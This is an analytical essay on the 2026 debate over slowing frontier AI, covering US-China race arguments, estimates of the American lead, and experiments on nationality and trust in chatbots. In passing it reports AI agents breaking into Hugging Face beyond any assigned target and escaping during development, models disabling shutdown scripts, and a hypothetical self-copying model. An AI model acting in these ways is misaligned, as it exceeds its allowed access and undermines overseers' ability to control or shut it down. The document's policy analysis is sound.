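Amodei took the word "pacing" from "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. A copy of the signatures saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives, including Amodei, also signed.

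*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter. The signatories say that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Governments and companies may then need to buy time, they say, but competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown.

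The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not mention China. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree among themselves, so the number of signatures is evidence of support for having a way to slow development, but much weaker evidence of agreement on when to use it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two laboratories can each race or slow down. Each would most like to race while the other slows down, and would least like to slow down while the other races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slow down. A promise to slow down gives little assurance, because each laboratory gains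 by breaking it.

The problem changes if a laboratory believes that racing could make it lose control of its own systems. It would rather slow down with its rival than win alone, and would race only if it feared that the rival would. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Reliable checks on the other side could be enough to end the race, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties for cheating. Which game the United States and China are playing depends on whether their leaders think uncontrolled AI would hurt the winner as well.

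In early September, the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI went further than the employees. They wrote in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's essay and its passages on China

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

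His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements could be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them. Training and technical progress would continue throughout.

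KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. He wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wrote that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation, so he was asking China to join a slowdown while the United States restricted its access to chips.

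Anthropic had held this view of China for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, said that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor under American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, from using its models.

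On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to the Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve later ones. He also wants the United States to block chip shipments to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's outputs. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, but planned to test a waiting period of only 14 days.

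### The replies from Beijing and Washington

The state-run newspaper Global Times replied on 13 September, the day after the first essay, calling it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper also accused Amodei of wanting to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi Jinping, but KNBA attributes it to the newspaper's editorial. A state newspaper's editorial commits the Chinese government to much less than a statement by Xi would.

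China Daily, another state newspaper, ran an opinion article calling the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was more careful. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. He did not deny that AI was dangerous, and the next day he called for stronger safeguards to keep it under control.

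Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published his own warning on the same day as the Global Times editorial. Citing the capabilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Chen and Amodei both considered the most advanced models dangerous, and each was especially worried about the other's country having them.

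Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, thinks the Chinese response looked more dismissive than it was, because Beijing was already planning a good deal of AI regulation. The safety framework TC260 released that week supports her view, because it discusses models that disable their shutdown scripts. In 2024, senior Chinese scientists had also called for red lines on systems that copy or improve themselves. They could share Amodei's concern about losing control of AI without accepting his terms.

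Trump responded on 14 September by calling efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes his slogan "whoever wins AI wins". According to Schaefer, the Trump administration held that the United States could not risk slowing down because China was not.

### The race argument

The case against slowing down rests on three premises:

1. If the United States slows down, China will not.
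2. China will then overtake the United States.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of continuing at full speed.

Leading Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models. In September, American security agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said distillation was common practice.

There is less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, told ChinaTalk in May that Chinese regulators were stopping laboratories from buying the Nvidia chips they wanted, for fear of giving Washington leverage. A government racing to build AGI would have good reason to allow those purchases. In the same conversation,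 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a Chinese policy of spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and other industries.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, had already challenged the idea that China is racing to AGI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He warned that governments that believe in such a race may create one. The chip policy does not settle whether China is racing, since protecting domestic chipmakers could also be part of a long race. And the first premise requires only that Chinese companies maintain their present pace, whatever their government's goal.

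Whether Chinese companies could keep that speed depends on how much they learn from American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who face less wind because they ride behind the leader. They can distil American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after it is new. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would lose some of this advantage.

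### How much time the American lead could buy

The research group Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds roughly two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The British and American testing institutes give estimates close to Epoch's, ranging from four to eight months.

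The think tank IFP bases another estimate on computing power. It calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives a smaller ratio, with 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China, but it compares whole countries rather than top laboratories.

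IFP's figures allow a rough test of the second premise. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months if all four add the same amount of time. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose about half of the 6.5-month lead that remains after distillation, and they would have to give up three quarters to lose all of it. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if computing power were limited.

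A lasting slowdown is harder to sustain. Suppose the lead is L months, American progress falls to a fraction s of its normal pace, and China continues at full speed. China catches up after t months, where:

t = L / (1 − s)

If the United States leads China by seven months and slows to half its normal speed, China catches up after 14 months. By then the United States has made seven months' worth of progress, so it is seven months behind its normal schedule. If it slows to a quarter of its normal speed, China catches up after just over nine months, and the delay is again seven months. However sharply the United States slows down, it can delay its own progress by at most the length of its lead before China catches up.

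On these assumptions, the present lead would provide seven to nine extra months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely, which would just reach the lower end of his range. This helps explain why he wants tougher measures on chips and distillation as well as a slowdown.

The calculation probably understates the time available, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American progress slowed. ChinaTalk gives the example of American laboratories delaying each model's release by six months for extra testing. If following American work saves China about six months, the gap may hardly change. But delaying release does not protect against a model escaping during development, as OpenAI's agents did.

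All these figures are uncertain. IFP had little evidence on distillation beyond cases such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and the benefit of distillation may be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The second premise is therefore possible but far from certain, and it is less likely to hold for a short slowdown than for a long one.

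### Whether a lead buys safety

A country's lead in AI improves safety only if the country is willing to give up some of that lead to make AI safer. Amodei argues for keeping China behind so that American companies have time to be careful, whereas Trump wants the lead itself. If the government treats every lost month as a defeat, even a two-year lead would give companies no extra time for testing.

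Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the American lead over China would be too short even if it were used for safety work. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiating. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

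Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. A well-protected American lead might provide nearly enough time if alignment needs a year or two of extra work, but no plausible lead would be long enough if it needs a decade. Neither can cite a precedent, because nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people.

The third premise depends on what a Chinese lead would mean. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

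That last question is a serious problem for the race argument. If AI becomes as powerful as the argument's supporters expect, a Chinese lead would matter more, but an American accident would also do more harm. There are good reasons to worry about a one-party state having the world's strongest AI, particularly one that already requires models to follow its political line. But to establish the third premise, supporters would have to compare that danger with the danger of haste, and most describe only the danger of a Chinese lead.

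Some American critics of Amodei make arguments that depend less on China. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. It also warns that an international agreement could bring foreign limits on speech into the United States. The GPT-2 case is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but OpenAI was warning about harms that had not yet happened, whereas the agents' break-in at Hugging Face had already taken place.

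### The argument from advantage

The Chinese newspapers' argument also has three premises:

1. The United States leads in AI, and Anthropic is among the leading companies.
2. The proposal would protect that lead and hold back those behind.
3. A warning that benefits the person who gives it does not deserve belief.

The first premise is mostly true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar point from inside the United States. He noted that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

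Amodei's proposal combines export controls with a slowdown in AI development, and Global Times called both containment. It had good grounds to say this of the export controls, because they hold China back without limiting American laboratories, and keeping the American lead is one of Amodei's stated aims. It had much weaker grounds for applying the word to the slowdown, which falls first on American laboratories and gives China a chance to catch up.

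Amodei's opponents disagreed about who would gain from his plan because they were reacting to different halves of it. Four days after his essay appeared, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against the plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Global Times had just described the same plan as an attack on China.

The third premise is false as a general rule. Whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face does not depend on Anthropic's share price, and both Hugging Face and the evaluators at METR reported the attack. Amodei's forecast of a botnet within 6 to 12 months is different, because readers have to rely on his judgement. His financial interest is a fair reason to discount the forecast until others confirm it, and it would be just as good a reason if he ran a company in Paris or Shenzhen.

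Some evidence also points against a purely commercial motive. OpenAI's employees signed the July letter too, and would gain little by protecting Anthropic's position. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Such a ban would hurt Anthropic much more than any rule Amodei has proposed, so they are very unlikely to have adopted the warning to help his company.

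The race argument also serves the interests of some who make it, so self-interest alone is not a reason to reject only the opposing view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to Trump in January 2025. It read "America Must Win the AI War." The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese domination in an essay against AI safety regulation. China also has interests to protect, since about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese base models, according to Trivium.

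Who benefits from an agreement matters for its terms. A Chinese official could accept everything Amodei says about runaway agents and still refuse a deal that kept China permanently in second place. That objection would be a reason to negotiate over chips, but it would not show that the agents are safe.

### What rivals could share

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall and colleagues considered a narrower form of cooperation. They judged each area of safety research by whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They found that joint work may be suitable on shared protocols and on verification mechanisms, which let each side check that the other is keeping an agreement.

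An agreed procedure for reporting an escaped agent, for example, would reveal little about how either country trains its models. A verification tool is useful to both sides only if both trust it, which is a reason to build it together. These are also the kinds of tools requested in the July letter, and progress on them would not require either government to slow AI development first.

Sharing safety tests is riskier. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability can indirectly help a developer build that ability. An American laboratory could safely describe the general design of a biological test, but sharing its detailed questions about viruses might do harm. Sheehan thinks the two countries could share fairly general information about testing, and that this is worthwhile for the United States because Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks are far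 behind American ones and a dangerous Chinese model would threaten Americans too.

### Talks between the two governments

The Biden administration pressed China to discuss AI safety. Gewirtz, who served in the administration, says Beijing was unreceptive at first, partly because of export controls, but later saw little risk in talking. In November 2024 the two governments agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

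The Trump administration dismissed AI safety at first. Gewirtz says officials began to take it more seriously in spring 2026, after Anthropic briefed them on the hacking ability of its Mythos model. Before Trump and Xi met in May, both governments indicated that AI would come up. Sheehan believed the American side was pushing the subject. He had very low expectations of a grand bargain or a hotline, and hoped instead for technical talks about testing.

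By September, the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners were holding talks about financial stability and criminal misuse of AI. The Korea Times urged them to add loss of control and self-improving AI to the agenda. Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which was more than Sheehan had expected in May. The governments also planned to hold a regular dialogue on AI from November. According to Reuters, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the Americans preferred "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

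It is unclear whether the November exchange took place or produced anything. When Amodei praised the White House's work with China on 30 November, he mentioned the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, both from September.

Any dialogue would have to deal with the conflict between cooperation and export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Hostile language may be an obstacle too. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The study did not cover political leaders, but leaders who need public support for an agreement may face the same resistance.

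A hotline avoids much of this conflict, because neither side has to give up chips or slow down to report an accident. But it depends on governments being willing to admit that an accident has happened. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on releasing open-weight models, but based on China's handling of COVID-19, she expects that China would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

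## Experiments and polls on nationality and trust

In the 2026 dispute over slowing AI development, politicians and newspapers judged a warning largely by which country it would help. Experiments suggest that nationality affects ordinary people's trust less and more narrowly. Americans who think a chatbot is Chinese are slightly more doubtful of its intentions, but they consider it just as competent and change their minds about as much after talking to it. Polls show clearer national preferences, and people trust AI models from their own country most. None of these studies varies the nationality behind a claim about AI safety, so they are only indirect evidence of how nationality affects trust in such claims.

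### One chatbot with two national labels

The most direct test of a national label is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 American adults debated OpenAI's GPT-4o for three rounds in April 2026. Some read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and the others read that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese company.

Each participant discussed one of two statements: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. The chatbot was instructed to argue against the participant's view.

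Before the debate, participants also rated two kinds of trust in the chatbot. Human-like trust is the belief that a system means well and is honest. Functionality trust is the belief that it is competent. A person can have one without the other, as when a patient thinks a surgeon is skilled but suspects her of recommending operations for the money.

The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the American-label group would report more human-like trust than a random person from the Chinese-label group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Functionality trust was almost identical in the two groups.

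The debate had a larger effect, moving participants an average of about 10 points (0.59 standard deviations) towards the chatbot's position. Liu and colleagues had predicted that the Chinese label would reduce this change, but found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

A result that is not significant may mean that there is no effect, or only that the study was too small to find one. An equivalence test helps to tell these apart:

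1. The researchers set limits for the difference, in this case 0.28 standard deviations in either direction.
2. They test whether the data are hard to reconcile with a true difference at the upper limit, and then do the same for the lower limit.
3. If the data fit badly with both, they conclude that the true difference lies between the limits.

Functionality trust passed this test easily (p = 0.003) and attitude change passed it narrowly (p = 0.037). If the label's true effect on attitude change had been as large as the limit, a result this close to zero would have occurred about 3.7% of the time.

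The limits are fairly wide, however. Liu and colleagues chose 0.28 because it was the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, but a smaller one could still matter. An effect of 0.28 is about five points on the attitude scale, roughly half the average change. The experiment is good evidence that the Chinese label did not halve the chatbot's persuasiveness, but weaker evidence that the label made no difference. A separate Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 12 to 1 overall, but by only 3.5 to 1 for the debates about surveillance.

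The transcripts also give no sign that people who saw the Chinese label argued harder against the chatbot, although they reported less trust in its intentions. Another language model, which was not shown the labels, scored all 1,209 messages that participants wrote. Participants' stated views moved towards the chatbot's at about the same speed in both groups. Only 10 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, four in the American-label group and six in the Chinese-label group.

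Judging by the message counts, the American-label group had 181 people and the other had 222. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, so the American label may have been easier to forget. If so, the remaining participants in the two groups may differ slightly in how attentive they were.

The choice of topics matters more for AI safety. China gains nothing if an American changes his mind about social media. Liu and colleagues suggest that the label might have a larger effect when a chatbot argues for something that benefits its own country. Many claims about AI safety fit this description, because a Chinese company profits if people believe its model is safe, and its American competitors profit if they don't.

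People who ignore the label showing an AI's country of origin don't necessarily judge its arguments well. The chatbot argued against surveillance with supporters and for it with opponents, and both groups shifted toward its position. Liu and colleagues conclude that telling people where an AI comes from may give them little protection against foreign influence.

### Warnings about political bias

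A warning about party politics had a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried for three rounds to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold.

A quarter of the participants first saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that language models can be biased, though not in any particular direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. For half of this last group, the message also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party.

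Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning about the other party and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced the effect by 28%. The share of people who completely gave up their mistaken belief dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

The stronger warning also made people write more and argue more in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison had considered that people might instead stop listening to a source they thought was biased. As far as the data can show, the warning worked equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

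These results are consistent with the experiment on the Chinese label. The stronger warning reduced persuasion by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is within the limits Liu and colleagues used. With 403 participants, their experiment would have missed an effect of that size about one time in three. The Chinese label could therefore reduce persuasion almost as much as the party warning, although they found no evidence that it does.

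If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest that China may seem more distant to Americans than the party they oppose. Another possible explanation is that the warning gave a reason for doubt, skewed training data, while the label gave only a country. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with a third version of the label experiment, in which they tell participants that Chinese law requires ZhengheAI to follow the government's political line. If persuasion fell only in that version, the stated reason for doubt would matter more than the country.

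A reason for distrust can still mislead people. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and was defending the consensus among economists, but people who discounted it because of the warning ended up further from that consensus than people who had read nothing.

### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

A survey in China also found that a model's origin affects users' feelings about it more than their judgements of its competence. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on cognitive trust (competence and reliability) and affective trust (emotional attachment and the sense that a system is on the user's side).

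These are similar but not identical to functionality trust and human-like trust. Affective trust, for example, included a willingness to share one's emotional state with the model. The table gives each gap in standard deviations, with a positive number favouring the participants' own country.

| Study | Participants | Gap in competence trust | Gap in trust in intentions or emotional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
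| Liu and colleagues | Americans | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Huang and colleagues | Chinese | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The Chinese figures are weaker evidence about nationality because DeepSeek and ChatGPT are different products. DeepSeek may write better Chinese, and people in mainland China need a workaround such as a VPN to use ChatGPT. The survey also began in February 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 became a worldwide success. Any of these could raise trust in DeepSeek among people who do not care where it comes from. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model under both labels.

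The preference for DeepSeek was much stronger among people with high trust in the Chinese government's handling of AI. They rated DeepSeek 0.43 points above ChatGPT on affective trust, on a five-point scale, and 0.19 points above it on competence. Among people with low trust, DeepSeek led by only 0.09 points on affective trust, and ChatGPT scored very slightly higher on competence. Being Chinese was therefore not enough to make users prefer a Chinese model. Huang and colleagues infer that people transfer their trust in institutions to the models those institutions regulate. This is plausible, but a single survey cannot show which attitude came first.

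Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. *Which AI do you trust?*, by Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang in Melbourne Asia Review, describes conversations with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen of them strongly preferred Chinese tools. One office worker wanted her data to stay in China because she would know how to seek legal protection there, but would not know whom to call if it leaked in the United States. A teacher chose the Chinese chatbot Doubao partly because it felt like supporting her own team.

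The office worker's reason is evidence-based in the sense used earlier, because it concerns which courts and officials can help her. An American who worries about data held in China could give the same reason. The teacher's reason is about nationality itself. It may be a good reason for choosing a product, but it is not evidence about whether Doubao's answers are correct.

The same person can also trust different countries for different purposes. A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things because she feared the American government might see her data, but preferred ChatGPT for complaining about her university, so that the Chinese authorities would not find out. A lawyer thought Chinese models gave prepared answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT at least offered specific criticisms. These examples show that "trust in Chinese AI" can combine several separate judgements,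 though a sample of twenty people from one city cannot establish how common these views are.

*One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a study presented at the University of Hong Kong, asked participants to evaluate a model labelled as domestic, from a rival foreign power, or from an international open-source community. The model's performance was the same under each label. The third label makes it possible to tell whether people object to anything foreign or only to a rival. The abstract reports that people judged AI partly by its geopolitical identity, and that messages about technological threats lowered positive feelings towards a foreign system. It gives no effect sizes, so it adds little yet to the comparison between American and Chinese participants.

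### Polls across countries

Polls cover many more countries than the experiments do, but they measure what people say about a country's AI without holding the model constant. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, including close American allies such as Britain, Canada and France, a clear majority thought China had overtaken the United States in AI capability.

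The ranking for trust was different. People trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models, with American models just behind. Many people strongly trusted Chinese models, but many others strongly distrusted them.

Japan's position suggests that respondents were partly rating countries rather than models, since few people outside Japan are likely to have used a Japanese chatbot. Stated distrust also did not reliably predict whether people used a model. About 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust American models, but most of them still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

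Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports on 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. In the median country, 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. In half of the countries, people trusted their own government more than any of the three.

The choice of countries could explain much or all of this reversal, so these figures do not show that trust has moved from Europe to China. A year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) asked the same questions in 25 other countries and found the most trust in the EU and the least in China. Pew has also found that people in middle-income countries tend to view China more favourably than people in rich countries do.

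People's general opinion of a country seems to affect whether they trust it to regulate AI. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to do so, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. The two groups probably knew about the same amount about Chinese AI rules. People who like China for its trade or investment may extend that goodwill to a subject they know little about.

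People can be biased towards their own country as well as against others, so trusting a domestic regulator should require as much evidence as trusting a foreign one. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, although neither country has a frontier developer or belongs to the international network of safety institutes. They may have good reasons, such as confidence in their courts.

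Trust in a regulator also differs from trust in a model, so poll results on one are a poor substitute for results on the other. For example, a Malaysian might believe that Beijing controls its AI companies firmly and, for that reason, refuse to type anything private into DeepSeek.

### Language models as judges of texts

People increasingly ask language models to grade or sort texts, so a model's reaction to an author's nationality matters too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. The models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

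In one condition, the prompt named no author. In others, it attributed the same statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model. With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of models. When the prompt attributed the statement to a person from China, agreement fell for all four models.

DeepSeek, the Chinese model, showed the largest effect. Its agreement was about 6 percentage points lower when the author was described as Chinese than when no author was named. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and less than 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

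Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but one of their examples seems to reflect a rule about what Chinese people ought to think more than an assumption that Chinese authors are unreliable. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the principle that Taiwan belongs to China. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement was slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese authors.

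Agreement is also different from a judgement of quality, and the tested models are now old. Still, the result points to a practical risk. A government office might use a language model to choose which of 1,000 AI safety reports its staff should read. If the model marks reports from Chinese universities down by even a few points, staff will miss some good ones near the cut-off, and nobody will know why.

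This problem is easier to check for than human prejudice. The office can remove names, institutions and countries before the model rates the reports, then restore them and have the model rate the reports again. If the scores change, the nationality or the institution has affected them. The office may sometimes want to consider an institution's record, but its staff can do that openly after reading the report.

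### Whether mentioning China changes support for regulation

Change Research's April 2026 survey, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents.

In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports a similar ranking from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI will take their work. The campaign therefore had an interest in the result. The poll also seems to have compared support for separate goals, so a voter could support both guardrails and an American lead without having to choose between them.

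Support for an American lead in AI depends on how pollsters ask about it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate the importance of U.S. leadership from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI development, while 22% considered it not too important or not important at all.

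The race argument, that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China in AI, may mean little to voters who think China is already ahead. In the Pew survey, only 12% of Americans thought the United States was ahead, 36% thought China was, and a third were not sure. Testing institutes, however, put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones.

None of these polls shows how mentioning China affects people's answers, because everyone in a given poll heard the same question. Measuring that effect would require asking a random half of respondents whether they want stricter AI rules, asking the other half whether they want them even if China takes the lead, and comparing the two groups' answers.

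GovAI's 2019 survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly assigned Americans to consider different arguments about an arms race between the two countries. It concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the trade-offs between policies. The experiment did not test whether rivalry with China reduces support for safety rules, and it took place before most people had used a chatbot or heard of a Chinese one.

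### An experiment on safety claims

An experiment on AI safety claims could combine the strengths of these studies. Participants would read that a frontier model had copied itself to another computer during a test. The report would name a laboratory in either Shanghai or San Francisco. Half of each group would also read that the laboratory had published its data and that outside researchers had repeated the result. Everyone would then say how likely the finding was to be true and whether governments should act on it.

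People who accept the race argument might answer the two questions differently, so both are needed. The information about replication matters even more. If people distrust the Shanghai laboratory only because they know nothing else about it, most of the gap between the two laboratories should disappear once they learn that others have repeated the test. If the gap stays as wide, nationality is affecting their judgement despite the evidence.

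Such an experiment would need nearly 800 people, about twice as many as Liu and colleagues had, to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two equal groups. Testing whether replication narrows the gap would take even more people, because it means comparing two differences. Running the experiment in China as well as the United States would show whether Chinese readers discount work from a Californian laboratory in the same way.

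### How much a reader should change their mind

Experiments can show how people react to a flag, but not how they should. Bayes' rule gives a standard for comparison. It states how far a piece of evidence E should change the probability that a model is safe:

P(safe | E) = P(E | safe) × P(safe) / [P(E | safe) × P(safe) + P(E | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

The following numbers are invented. A buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is safe enough for her company, and the developer assures her that it is. Developers give this assurance for 90% of safe models, but also for 60% of unsafe ones, because they want to sell both. Out of 100 such models, developers would give the assurance for 27 of the 30 safe ones and 42 of the 70 unsafe ones. The chance that an assured model is safe is therefore 27 out of 69, or 39%.

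Now suppose that the model passes an outside test, which also passes 90% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones. Of the 100 models, 27 safe ones and 7 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 27 in 34 chance of being safe, or 79%. Starting with the same doubts in both cases, the buyer becomes 9 points more confident after the assurance and 49 points more confident after the test, because unsafe models often come with an assurance but seldom pass the test.

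The developer's country can affect the buyer's starting probability. She might start lower, for example, if companies in that country have a worse record. The table shows what happens if she starts at 20%, 30% or 50%.

| Starting probability that the model is safe | After the developer's assurance | After the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 30% | 39% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

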